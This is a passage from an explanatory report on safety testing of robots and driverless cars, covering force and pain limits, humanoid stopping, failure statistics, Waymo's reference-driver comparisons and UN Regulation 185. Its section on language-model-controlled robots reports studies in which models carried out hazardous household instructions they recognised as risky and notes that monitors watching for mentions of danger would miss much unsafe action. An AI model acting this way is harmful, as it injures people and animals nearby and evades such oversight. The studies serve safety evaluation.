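| S_r | Robot's travel before it reacts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | Robot's stopping distance | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.05 m |
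| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | Assumed | 0.01 m |
| S_p | Separation distance | Sum | 1.05 m |

The person's travel makes up more than half of the total distance. The person travels another 16 centimetres for every extra tenth of a second the robot takes to stop, so testers should measure the stopping time at the robot's highest speed and with its heaviest load.

The default of 1.6 metres per second is a walking speed, used when a system does not measure how fast people are moving. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres before this robot stopped, and the separation distance would have to be 1.61 metres. This hardly matters in a factory, but it matters in a home, where a child may run towards the robot.

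Published distances vary a good deal. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 metres, before sensor margins, for a larger arm with a top speed of 5 metres per second. That figure assumes the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and travels 5 centimetres as it does so. An arm braking steadily from 5 metres per second in that time would travel 25 centimetres, so the figure is about 20 centimetres too short for that speed. It would suit an arm moving at about 1 metre per second.

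Better sensing lets a robot work safely at a shorter distance from people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that track a person continuously and calculate everywhere that the person and the robot could be by the time the robot stops. With these systems, a robot can keep working when someone is about 0.2 metres away, but it cannot hand someone a cup if it must always keep some distance from them.

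### Limiting the force of a collision

If contact is possible, the robot has to be slow enough that the collision stays below a force limit for whichever part of the body it hits. ISO/TS 15066 treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the flesh. Zanella and colleagues derive the greatest permitted speed from this model in four steps:

1. A robot of effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a stationary body part of effective mass m_H. Its kinetic energy is ½ m_R v².
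2. The spring compresses, which slows the robot and pushes the body part along, until both move at the same speed. Because momentum stays the same, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). The force is greatest at this moment.
3. The kinetic energy lost by then is ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).
4. The spring has stored that energy. A spring of stiffness k stores F² / (2k) when the force on it is F, so setting F to the limit F_max gives:

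v_max = F_max / √(μ × k)

A table in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) gives a hand a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. The force limit applies to sustained pressure. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a limit of 280 newtons for the first half second of an impact.

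ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load counts as 12 kilograms. If the hand is free to recoil, the reduced mass μ is 0.57 kilograms. If the hand is trapped against a table, its effective mass m_H is effectively infinite, so μ is the robot's 12 kilograms.

| Situation | Force limit | μ | Greatest permitted speed |
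|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand, brief impact | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Trapped hand, first half second | 280 N | 12 kg | 0.30 m/s |
| Trapped hand, sustained pressure | 140 N | 12 kg | 0.15 m/s |

The arm may move nine times as fast near a hand that is free to move as near one it could trap and keep pressing on. Much of a test therefore consists of finding the places where the arm could trap someone, such as between the gripper and a workbench.

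The middle row is disputed. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes brief impacts, where the body part can recoil, from sustained contact, where it cannot. A trapped hand that receives a short blow does not fit either category well. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a study of this ambiguity, describes four ways to interpret such a contact. Two testers following the specification could permit speeds that differ by a factor of two.

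Interpretation also affects the calculated speed limits. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculates limits for two real robot arms of 0.13 and 0.16 metres per second when the person's hand is trapped, and 0.26 and 0.32 when it is free. Both speeds exactly double, as the force limit does, so the calculation evidently left out the free hand's recoil. Including it would have permitted speeds several times higher.

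The estimate of the robot's mass can also be unsafely low. How heavy an arm feels in a collision depends on its posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues report that the half-mass rule is often too cautious, but too lenient in some postures. If the arm in the example felt like 18 kilograms instead of 12, the force on a trapped hand at the "safe" speed of 0.15 metres per second would be 171 newtons, above the limit of 140.

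The derivation leaves out the robot's motors, which can keep pushing a trapped hand after the impact is over. Software can reduce that push. In simulation, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's controller also makes an arm respond to contact as if it were lighter, which raises the permitted speed. But in the spring model, the force on a free hand peaks only about 4 milliseconds after contact, so a controller that updates 500 times a second can update only about twice before the peak. A tester should measure the force a physical arm exerts before accepting the higher speed.

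### Measuring a collision

The measuring device stands in for the body part, with a spring as stiff as the flesh it represents, a soft cover and a sensor that records force over time. The tester puts it where the robot could hit or trap someone, runs the robot into it at working speed, and compares the readings with the separate limits for the first half second of contact and for the time after it. Hartmann and colleagues note that the advisory annex now specifies the springs, covers and calibration, but that testers still choose the measuring points from experience. The search for hazardous worker behaviour in simulated factories can reveal points they would have missed.

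A test device that can slide away like a free hand may still be too heavy. The one in the soft-skin experiments had a mass of 5.3 kilograms, almost nine times a hand's effective mass. By the formula, the example arm moving at 1.35 metres per second would produce about 710 newtons on that device, compared with 280 on a hand. A tester who didn't correct the reading would limit the arm to about 0.53 metres per second. This mistake errs on the side of safety, but it gives the company a reason to distrust the test.

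Pressure is harder to measure than force. A robot's flat side and the tip of its screwdriver may push equally hard, but the tip concentrates the force on a few square millimetres of skin. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to record pressure with a thin film on the striking surface. The film did not cover the contact area evenly and was probably too slow for the brief pressure peaks, so they discarded the data.

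Any change to the robot can make old measurements invalid. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* cites a British government report that says contact force is influenced by the robot's speed, mass, shape and software, and by how quickly it detects a collision. A software update that delays detection by 50 milliseconds could cause a robot that had passed to fail, without any visible change to the arm.

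Hartmann and colleagues hope that simulation will eventually replace many of these measurements. But contact is hard to simulate because it involves friction and the deformation of materials, which Chur and colleagues list among the things that robot simulators reproduce poorly.

### Whose pain set the limits

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based largely on a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The contact was slow, and Zanella and colleagues explain that the limits for brief impacts, which are twice as high, come from other evidence.

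Later studies have measured pain in more ways. They include *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, impact tests by Han and colleagues, and *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Participants | Places on the body | Special feature |
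|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz | 100 healthy adults | 29 | Basis of the ISO limits |
| Park and colleagues | 90 Korean men | 15 | Included the forehead |
| *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* | 40 men | 29 | Also measured the most pain people could bear |
| Han and colleagues | 37 men aged 19 to 32 | 2 | Real impacts from a pendulum |
| Lucas and colleagues | 11 men aged 23 to 58 | 6 | Three sizes of probe |

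In the study of 40 men, average pain onset ranged from 23.7 to 106.9 newtons, depending on the part of the body. Eleven of the twelve sustained force limits in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's table are above that range. A robot pressing at the limit would probably have hurt the average participant almost everywhere except the face, where the limit is 65 newtons. The choice of probe may explain part of the difference. Pain is also a cautious standard, since Lucas and colleagues cite research in which it took about three times as much force to injure someone as to cause slight pain.

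Han and colleagues swung a metal weight at each man's upper arm and thigh, starting at 0.8 metres per second and raising the speed by 0.1 each time until he reported pain, up to a maximum of 2 metres per second. A narrow wedge typically caused pain at a lower force than a rounded cylinder, so one force limit per body part cannot suit every shape of robot. The skin reddened in two cases, and nobody had a bruise.

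Spreading the force over a larger area should help, and Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area allows twice the speed if pressure is the limiting factor. But Lucas and colleagues found that the force at which men felt pain just above the elbow did not rise steadily with probe width. It averaged 20 newtons with a probe 7 millimetres wide, 64 newtons at 14 millimetres and 32 newtons at 24 millimetres. The researchers cannot yet explain the drop. They tested 11 men, whose results differed widely, but the drop is a reason to measure each gripper instead of assuming that a wider one is safer.

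All four later studies recruited only men. Han and colleagues had too few female applicants, and the funder of Lucas and colleagues' study asked for men only. Lucas and colleagues cite evidence that young women tend to feel pain at lower pressure than men of the same age, and older people at lower pressure than younger ones. Han and colleagues also turned away people with diabetes, high blood pressure or disorders of the muscles and nerves, which would have excluded most residents of a care home.

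None of these studies included children, since researchers can't ethically hit children to find their pain limits. Crash-test dummies provide a partial substitute. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a service robot into adult and child dummies at 3.1 metres per second. They estimated that the child's risk of serious injury was 14% for the head, 20% for the neck and 50% for the chest. The adult's main risk was a broken shin, at 33%. The same robot can therefore pass a chest-injury test with an adult dummy and fail it with a child dummy because it hits them in different places.

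Both dummies were also at risk of severe head injury from hitting the ground afterwards. The two-mass formula ends at the moment of greatest compression, so it doesn't cover a fall. According to Paez-Granados and Billard, keeping the combined speed of the robot and the person at impact below 1.5 metres per second can reduce the impact risks to below 5%. A child running at 2 metres per second into a robot moving towards them at 0.5 would exceed that speed.

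### A care robot that has to push

For a robot that helps people stand up, a force limit designed for accidental contact can be too strict or too lenient. If a resident weighs 60 kilograms and the robot carries 40% of her weight through a pad behind her back and shoulders, the force is about 235 newtons. That exceeds the 210-newton limit for sustained contact there, even when the lift goes well. But spread over a pad of 300 square centimetres, the pressure is less than 1 newton per square centimetre, and the lowest average pressure at which the 40 men felt pain was 22.

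Pressure is the more useful measurement here, but the sensor has to cover the whole pad, because a fold in clothing or a hard edge can concentrate the load. The tester also has to measure how long the pressure lasts, because a level that healthy men tolerate for a few seconds could damage an old person's skin over several minutes.

If the resident changes her mind halfway and sits down, the robot may suddenly have to carry her full weight, about 590 newtons. To hold her, it would have to press almost three times as hard as the 210-newton limit allows, so a robot that kept strictly to the limit would let her drop. The test therefore needs a weighted dummy that stops supporting itself at different heights, and a pass rule based on the fall as well as the force.

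Hartmann and colleagues list medical robots, home products, robots that serve the public and equipment for lifting people among the exclusions from ISO 10218. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including machines that carry people or help them move. ISO has since drafted a revision that extends it to service robots more widely.

### Humanoids that fall when they stop

An industrial arm usually becomes safe when it loses power because its brakes hold it still, but a walking humanoid falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". This goes beyond the earlier warning that a safe stop can cause harm, because a humanoid needs working motors, sensors and software just to stand still.

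A falling humanoid has far more energy than the contact limits allow. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules. In the spring model, a person's chest reaches its limit for brief contact after absorbing about 1.6 joules. Only part of the robot's energy would go into a person it fell on, but even 1% of the 470 joules would exceed that limit.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes around a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, which detects anyone who crosses its beams, protected the open side. When somebody crossed it, a safety controller would send a stop command by radio and the robot would halt in a balanced stance.

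That halt took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. A robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step before it can stop, and it may lose its balance if it brakes too sharply. Testers of humanoids therefore can't assume that a faster stop is safer, as they could with ordinary machinery. They have to find the speed at which stopping itself causes a fall.

Ding and colleagues put the whole response, from the light curtain to the final stance, at about 1.1 seconds in the worst case. Their largest values for each stage add up to 1.27 seconds, because the radio link can be delayed by up to 0.19 seconds before the system treats it as broken. In 1.27 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2 metres, more than the width of the workspace. Any movement of the robot towards the person adds to that distance.

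The testers also cut the robot's communications 12 times, in four ways. It came to a balanced stop every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. After 12 trials without a fall, the true fall rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Results for reliability and stopping distance are still to come.

More trials would narrow that range but wouldn't explain how the balancing software works. Siemens can calculate that the two switches that cut power to an industrial arm will fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours. Ding and colleagues have no such figure for the G1's balance controller, which belongs to the robot's manufacturer. Developers of humanoids often train such controllers in simulation instead of writing rules for each movement. If a trained controller encounters an unfamiliar load, such as a child hanging from the robot's arm, it might make the robot take a sudden step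 that no test included. Even 1,000 trials without a fall would show only that the robot falls in fewer than about 0.3% of similar trials.

One proposal is to train a second program to predict whether the robot can still stop without falling, and to intervene before it is too late. Ding and colleagues think this could reduce the risk, but the program's predictions come from data and do not provide the failure rate that certification requires.

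ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues reported that industrial humanoids still had no dedicated safety standard. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

Manufacturers are trying to reduce how far their robots can fall. Agility Robotics announced its Digit 5 humanoid in September 2026. According to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), it continuously watches for people and responds by moving away, stopping or sitting down. A seated robot has less far to fall, and someone may be able to cut its power safely.

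So far, the only evidence for this design is a promotional video in which the robot sits down as a person comes round a corner. A corner is a good place to test it, because the person may already be close when the robot detects them. If sitting down took two seconds, the robot would have to detect a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second from at least 3.2 metres away to be seated before they reached it. Testers would also need to try it with the robot carrying its maximum load of 50 pounds, and check that the seated robot does not trip anyone or trap a foot.

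### Robots run by language models

Some experimental robots use a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that receives camera images and written instructions, to choose actions such as picking something up. Ordinary control software then moves the arm. Several teams tested such robots in late 2026, with poor results.

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 dangerous household scenes in a simulator. The possible victims included a baby, a human hand, a kitten and a puppy. Some instructions stated the harm, such as putting a knife on the baby, while others sounded innocent, such as closing a microwave when a cat was in the way of the door. No scene offered a safe way to finish the task, so the only safe response was to refuse.

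Ten of the twelve models recognised the danger in more than 87% of cases when the researchers asked whether an instruction was risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes when controlling the robot. The models did especially badly with poisoning hazards, such as medicine within a child's reach, where 61.1% of episodes ended in a harmful arrangement.

The model did not always avoid a danger it had taken into account. In the microwave scene, GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of the cat but hit the cat when closing the door. This was a failure of control as well as judgement, and a test that checked only the model's plan would have missed it.

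The test was demanding because the researchers reworded instructions to hide the danger or give an everyday reason for it, did not mention safety in the models' general instructions, and set adjustable models to a low level of reasoning. A commercial robot might do better with more time to reason and explicit safety rules. The scoring was sound, because human reviewers agreed with the simulator's harm classification in 98 of 100 sampled episodes.

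The study also covered eight vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. They almost never refused, and caused little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. Extra training on harmless tasks made them more capable and more harmful. A low harm rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with the robot's success rate in safe scenes. Chang and colleagues included twelve such scenes.

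*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compared chat with robot control more directly, using six models, eleven laboratory and household tasks and 11,480 episodes. Models chose a hazardous action in 14% of episodes when they answered questions about an imaginary robot, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. For the worst-affected model, the rate rose from 2% to 80%. Open-weight models accounted for most of the increase. A company that relied on a model's good behaviour in chat could badly misjudge how it would behave in a robot.

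In 73% of the unsafe episodes, Alt's models mentioned the hazard before they acted. Chang and colleagues' models mentioned neither the victim nor the hazard in about half of their unsafe episodes, though those models wrote their explanations after choosing their actions. A monitor that stops the robot whenever the model writes about danger would therefore prevent some harm but miss a good deal of it.

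In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a real two-armed robot, giving each model four unsafe instructions 20 times. One instruction was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", a baby doll, and four of the six models refused most of the time. The others were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in a pot of water. No model refused any of these more than once in 20 trials. The models apparently recognised an attack on a human figure much more readily than a fire or explosion that could injure people in the room.

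Leet and colleagues placed a separate program between the model and the robot to keep each command within the hardware's limits. Such a program could also enforce the speed limit of 0.15 metres per second for a trapped hand, whatever the model commanded, but it would need other information to recognise a knife. A blade that presses on 0.02 square centimetres of skin with a force of 20 newtons, a seventh of the hand's sustained limit, produces a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. That is almost twice the highest average pressure that the 40 men in the pain study could bear anywhere on the body. Neither a separation distance nor a force limit would prevent a child from being poisoned by medicine left within reach, because the poisoning involves no contact with the robot.

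## Deciding whether the test results are good enough

A tester who measures 120 newtons on an artificial hand can compare the reading with a published limit of 140. Most of what a machine does near people has no published limit, so evaluators have to decide which results justify releasing it. They can set a maximum failure rate and count encounters to check whether the machine stays within it. They can compare the machine with a reference human model, which represents how a competent, attentive person would have acted. Or they can ask the developer for a safety case, which combines different kinds of evidence in one argument.

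### Counting encounters without a failure

Suppose a machine fails in a fraction p of its encounters, and that one encounter does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through n encounters without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n encounters and no failures can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the highest failure rate still in play is the one for which:

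(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

To show with 95% confidence that a delivery robot fails less than once in a million encounters, its developer needs three million encounters without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the robot fails during the test, the test can continue, but it will need more encounters.

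| Failures during the test | Encounters needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

A good machine can also fail the test. A robot that fails once in three million encounters on average is three times as good as required, yet it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the first three million.

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. Human drivers in the United States were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years. Waymo's fleet would take about 16 months at its February 2026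 pace.

Counting works much better for common events. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cites an estimate that police-reported collisions happen about once every half a million miles in the United States. A fleet would need to drive only 1.5 million miles without such a collision to show that it was no worse, and Waymo's fleet covers that distance in under three days.

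Sixteen months is a long time for software to stay the same. Strictly, every update resets the mile count to zero, because the earlier miles were driven by a different version. Developers can argue that a small change leaves most of the evidence valid. This is often reasonable, but it is an engineering argument that the formula doesn't support. Repeated attempts cause a subtler problem. A release that is only just bad enough to be ruled out still has a 5% chance of a clean record. If a company tests up to 20 such releases and ships the first one that passes, it has a 64% chance of shipping a bad release.

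The formula also assumes that the test encounters resemble those in service. Suppose one encounter in 100 takes place on a narrow pavement in service, but only one in 1,000 did in testing because the developer tested mostly on wide pavements. Three million test encounters without a failure then include only 3,000 on narrow pavements, which rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000 on such pavements. A million encounters in service would include 10,000 on narrow pavements, and ten of those could end in a failure, which is ten times the permitted number.

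### Comparing the machine with an attentive driver

ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based testing of automated driving, offers two ways to set the pass mark. One sets a maximum accident rate, and the other requires the machine to prevent any accident that a reference model, a "competent and careful human driver", would have prevented. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that Waymo uses elements of both because a good average can hide poor performance in one kind of scenario. For example, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is 68% below that of human drivers, but that figure doesn't show how well the cars respond to children.

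Waymo's reference model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger when it develops. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver is like this all the time, because everyone glances away.

The response time is the hardest to define. In a laboratory, a light comes on and the experimenter starts a clock. On a street, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out, there is often no clear moment at which to start it. Waymo starts the clock when another road user first does something surprising and marks a second moment when the evidence of danger is complete. The time between them is the ramp-up time, and the model is a straight line fitted to recordings of real drivers:

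response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver's response time is 0.6 seconds plus half the time a hazard takes to become unmistakable. The driver would respond in 0.7 seconds to a child whose sudden run becomes unmistakable within 0.2 seconds, and in 1.6 seconds to a car that drifts across a lane over two seconds, so a fixed reaction time would be wrong for at least one of them.

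The model then brakes, with its deceleration rising by 30 m/s² each second until it reaches 8.3 m/s² after 0.28 seconds. From 17 mph, it stops about 4.5 metres after the braking begins. The simulation also runs versions in which the model swerves left or right while braking, discards those that leave the road, and keeps the best outcome. This makes the benchmark stricter, because a real driver has to choose without knowing how each option would turn out.

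Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Waymo's software replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's unexpected move. Of the 36 crashes that the responding driver could have affected, the software avoided 20 through ordinary driving, without an emergency manoeuvre. For the other 16, they compared the software's emergency response with the model's.

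| | Waymo's software | Attentive driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on crashes avoided, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Junction crashes avoided, out of 9 | 5 | 3 |

A lead of two crashes out of 16 is too small to establish much about emergencies in general, and the whole lead comes from crashes where vehicles were turning at junctions. These crashes can't show which driver is better at avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, because both drivers avoided all of them.

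Kusano and colleagues describe a far larger comparison, which Waymo ran before it started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo sorted over 13,000 simulated scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist, into 35 groups by type of conflict. The software passed because it had no more collisions than the model in any group, and no more serious collisions. A collision with a pedestrian counted as serious if the estimated probability of serious injury was at least 10% for an adult or 1.5% for a child. Waymo made the test stricter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists by giving the model a faster response.

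Two checks in the paper make this result more believable. Waymo repeated about 70 of the scenarios on a track with dummies and required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track did. It also reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed a test driver's intervention on real roads, found that 106, about a quarter, had no equivalent among its scenarios, and added them. That is a good way to find gaps, and a quarter is a lot for a list built on more than ten years of road testing.

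The result still depends on many of Waymo's own decisions. The company chose the scenarios, set the model's response time and judged the outcome. It did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the comparison gives no crash rate. It also did not assess whether a car that brakes or swerves to avoid one person is then hit by someone else.

Even with a numerical pass mark, much is left to judgement. In one group of simulated pedestrian scenarios, a new release of Waymo's software had more collisions than the old version. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, whereas the new one braked earlier and harder but sometimes made contact. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, since it still met the pass mark. That decision is defensible, but a company that wanted to release a worse version could have given a similar explanation.

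### Was the car in Santa Monica going too fast?

A Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica in January 2026, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of a school, then turned left into a street where five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, moved to the front of it and ran across the street through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet, or 1.6 seconds, earlier.

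Waymo says its car hit the girl at under 6 mph and that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. To produce that difference, the Waymo would have needed to start braking only about a quarter of a second before the human, assuming both braked as the reference model does and reached the girl at the same point in the road.

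Koopman doesn't dispute that the car reacted quickly, but he told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers react faster than old ones and have much worse safety records. He thinks a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off before any emergency arose, or taken another street. He adds in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that calling a crash unavoidable is unconvincing if a careful driver would have responded to the risk in the surroundings.

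A rough calculation shows what a slower approach would have been worth. Suppose the Waymo took 0.2 seconds to react once the girl came into view, an invented figure. Waymo's two impact speeds then imply about 0.45 seconds for the attentive human. Keeping those reaction times and the girl's starting point the same, and changing only the speed of approach, gives these impact speeds:

| Speed of approach | Waymo | Attentive human |
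|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 14 mph | Stops in time | 6 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

An attentive human driver approaching at 14 mph would have done as well as the Waymo did at 17 mph, and one approaching at 13 mph would not have hit the girl. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the Waymo would have stopped about half a metre short of her. These figures don't account for a slower car arriving later, when the girl would have been somewhere else, but they are enough to show that speed mattered at least as much as reaction time.

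Waymo's comparison doesn't measure how well the software avoids conflicts, because the reference model takes over at whatever speed the Waymo was already doing. Scanlon and colleagues state that their model evaluates only the response to a conflict, not managing hidden spots or slowing down in advance. In one of their cases, a human driver in a fatal crash had been going slightly below the speed limit. The model started at the Waymo's speed, which was exactly the limit, and ended up with a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real driver. In the same study, ordinary driving prevented 20 crashes and emergency manoeuvres prevented 12, so the benchmark leaves out the larger part of what made the software safe.

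In the car's defense, it was traveling 8 mph under the limit, and police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. But a speed limit is a maximum, and children near a school often cross in the wrong place. Koopman's objection is the stronger argument about how to test such cars, even if the investigators eventually decide that 17 mph was reasonable. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, asked Waymo to release its video, which would help outsiders check how much warning the car had.

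Scanlon and colleagues suggest a second reference model for this kind of foresight. A researcher could film a school street at drop-off time and record how fast drivers pass the double-parked cars. Someone would still have to decide which drivers count as careful. If most people drove past at 20 mph, the average would be a poor standard. A regulator who chose the slowest tenth instead would be deciding how much risk is acceptable, which the recordings can't show.

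For other machines, there aren't even recordings of people doing the job to compare against. Experienced carers could be filmed helping people out of chairs, but they feel a resident's weight shift through their hands, and a robot with different sensors might have to work differently to be as safe. A pavement robot has no close human counterpart, because it is 60 centimetres wide and cannot step off the kerb. The comparison is more natural for ships, because trained officers already do the job.

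### A small safety case

A safety case starts from a claim about the machine and breaks it into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to test. For example, the main claim for a driverless taxi might be that it yields safely to people crossing the road throughout its operational design domain.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down where someone may be hidden | Speeds in 5,000 passes of parked cars near schools, compared with careful human drivers | The recordings come from the school holidays |
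| It detects people in time | Track tests with adult and child dummies, by day, at night and in rain | The dummies reflect radar more strongly than people do |
| It copes with people who change their minds | 200,000 closed-loop simulations of people who hesitate or turn back | The simulated people check the traffic more often than real ones |
| It rarely fails in ordinary encounters | 300,000 supervised encounters without a failure, so fewer than one failure in 100,000 | An update changed the braking halfway through |
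| After hitting someone, it stays still until it has accounted for everyone nearby | Staged collisions with a dummy under the car | Every staged collision was head-on |

The argument connects these rows to the main claim. It has to give reasons why the five supporting claims are enough, usually by matching each hazard in a hazard analysis to the row that covers it. A reader can then look for hazards that have no row. For instance, no row here covers a police officer who waves the car on while someone is still crossing.

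A reviewer should spend most of the time on the third column. A safety case for Cruise's post-collision rules might have looked complete until someone asked what would happen if the software got the point of impact wrong. Small doubts also add up. If each of the five claims is 95% certain and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

A weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them want to release the machine. An RAF Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. UL 4600 and the new UN rules rely on safety cases, so their value depends heavily on whether an independent assessor tries to find flaws in the argument.

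### What UN Regulation No. 185 requires

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It isn't in force yet, because the legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had estimated that entry into force would take about a month. The regulation applies to cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheelers, so makers of pavement robots, drones and ships don't have to follow it, but they can borrow its methods.

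A manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence comes in several forms:

1. The manufacturer sets up a safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and correcting hazards over the whole life of the vehicle, and auditors check it.
2. It writes a safety case that draws on simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.
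3. It demonstrates that its simulations are credible.
4. Assessors run confirmatory tests of their own.
5. After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports what happens.

Much of the detail is in a guidance document that was still a draft in late 2026 and adds no obligations. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to the *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the forum's papers and minutes. A European Commission proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers the people in the tests. Those who play the users should resemble the people expected to use the vehicle, so a manufacturer may not rely on its engineers. For other road users, the tests should cover a "sufficiently broad" range of real behaviour and characteristics for the places where the vehicle will drive. A manufacturer would also be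 encouraged to explain its choice of participant numbers with calculations. If a car collides with someone during testing, the manufacturer has to find the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show what it changed.

An assessor must decide whether "sufficiently broad" means that a taxi company needs wheelchair users in its tests. The definition of "other road user" was also still under discussion. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the organisation Sentient Futures proposed in May that the definition include animals. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the matter, noting that the draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians.

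The group lists remote assistance and external displays among the subjects the first version does not address, though both matter a great deal for unsupervised machines. If a car had a display that misled pedestrians, or remote assistants who sometimes gave it bad advice, the assessor would therefore have to deal with the problem under the general requirement of no unreasonable risk.

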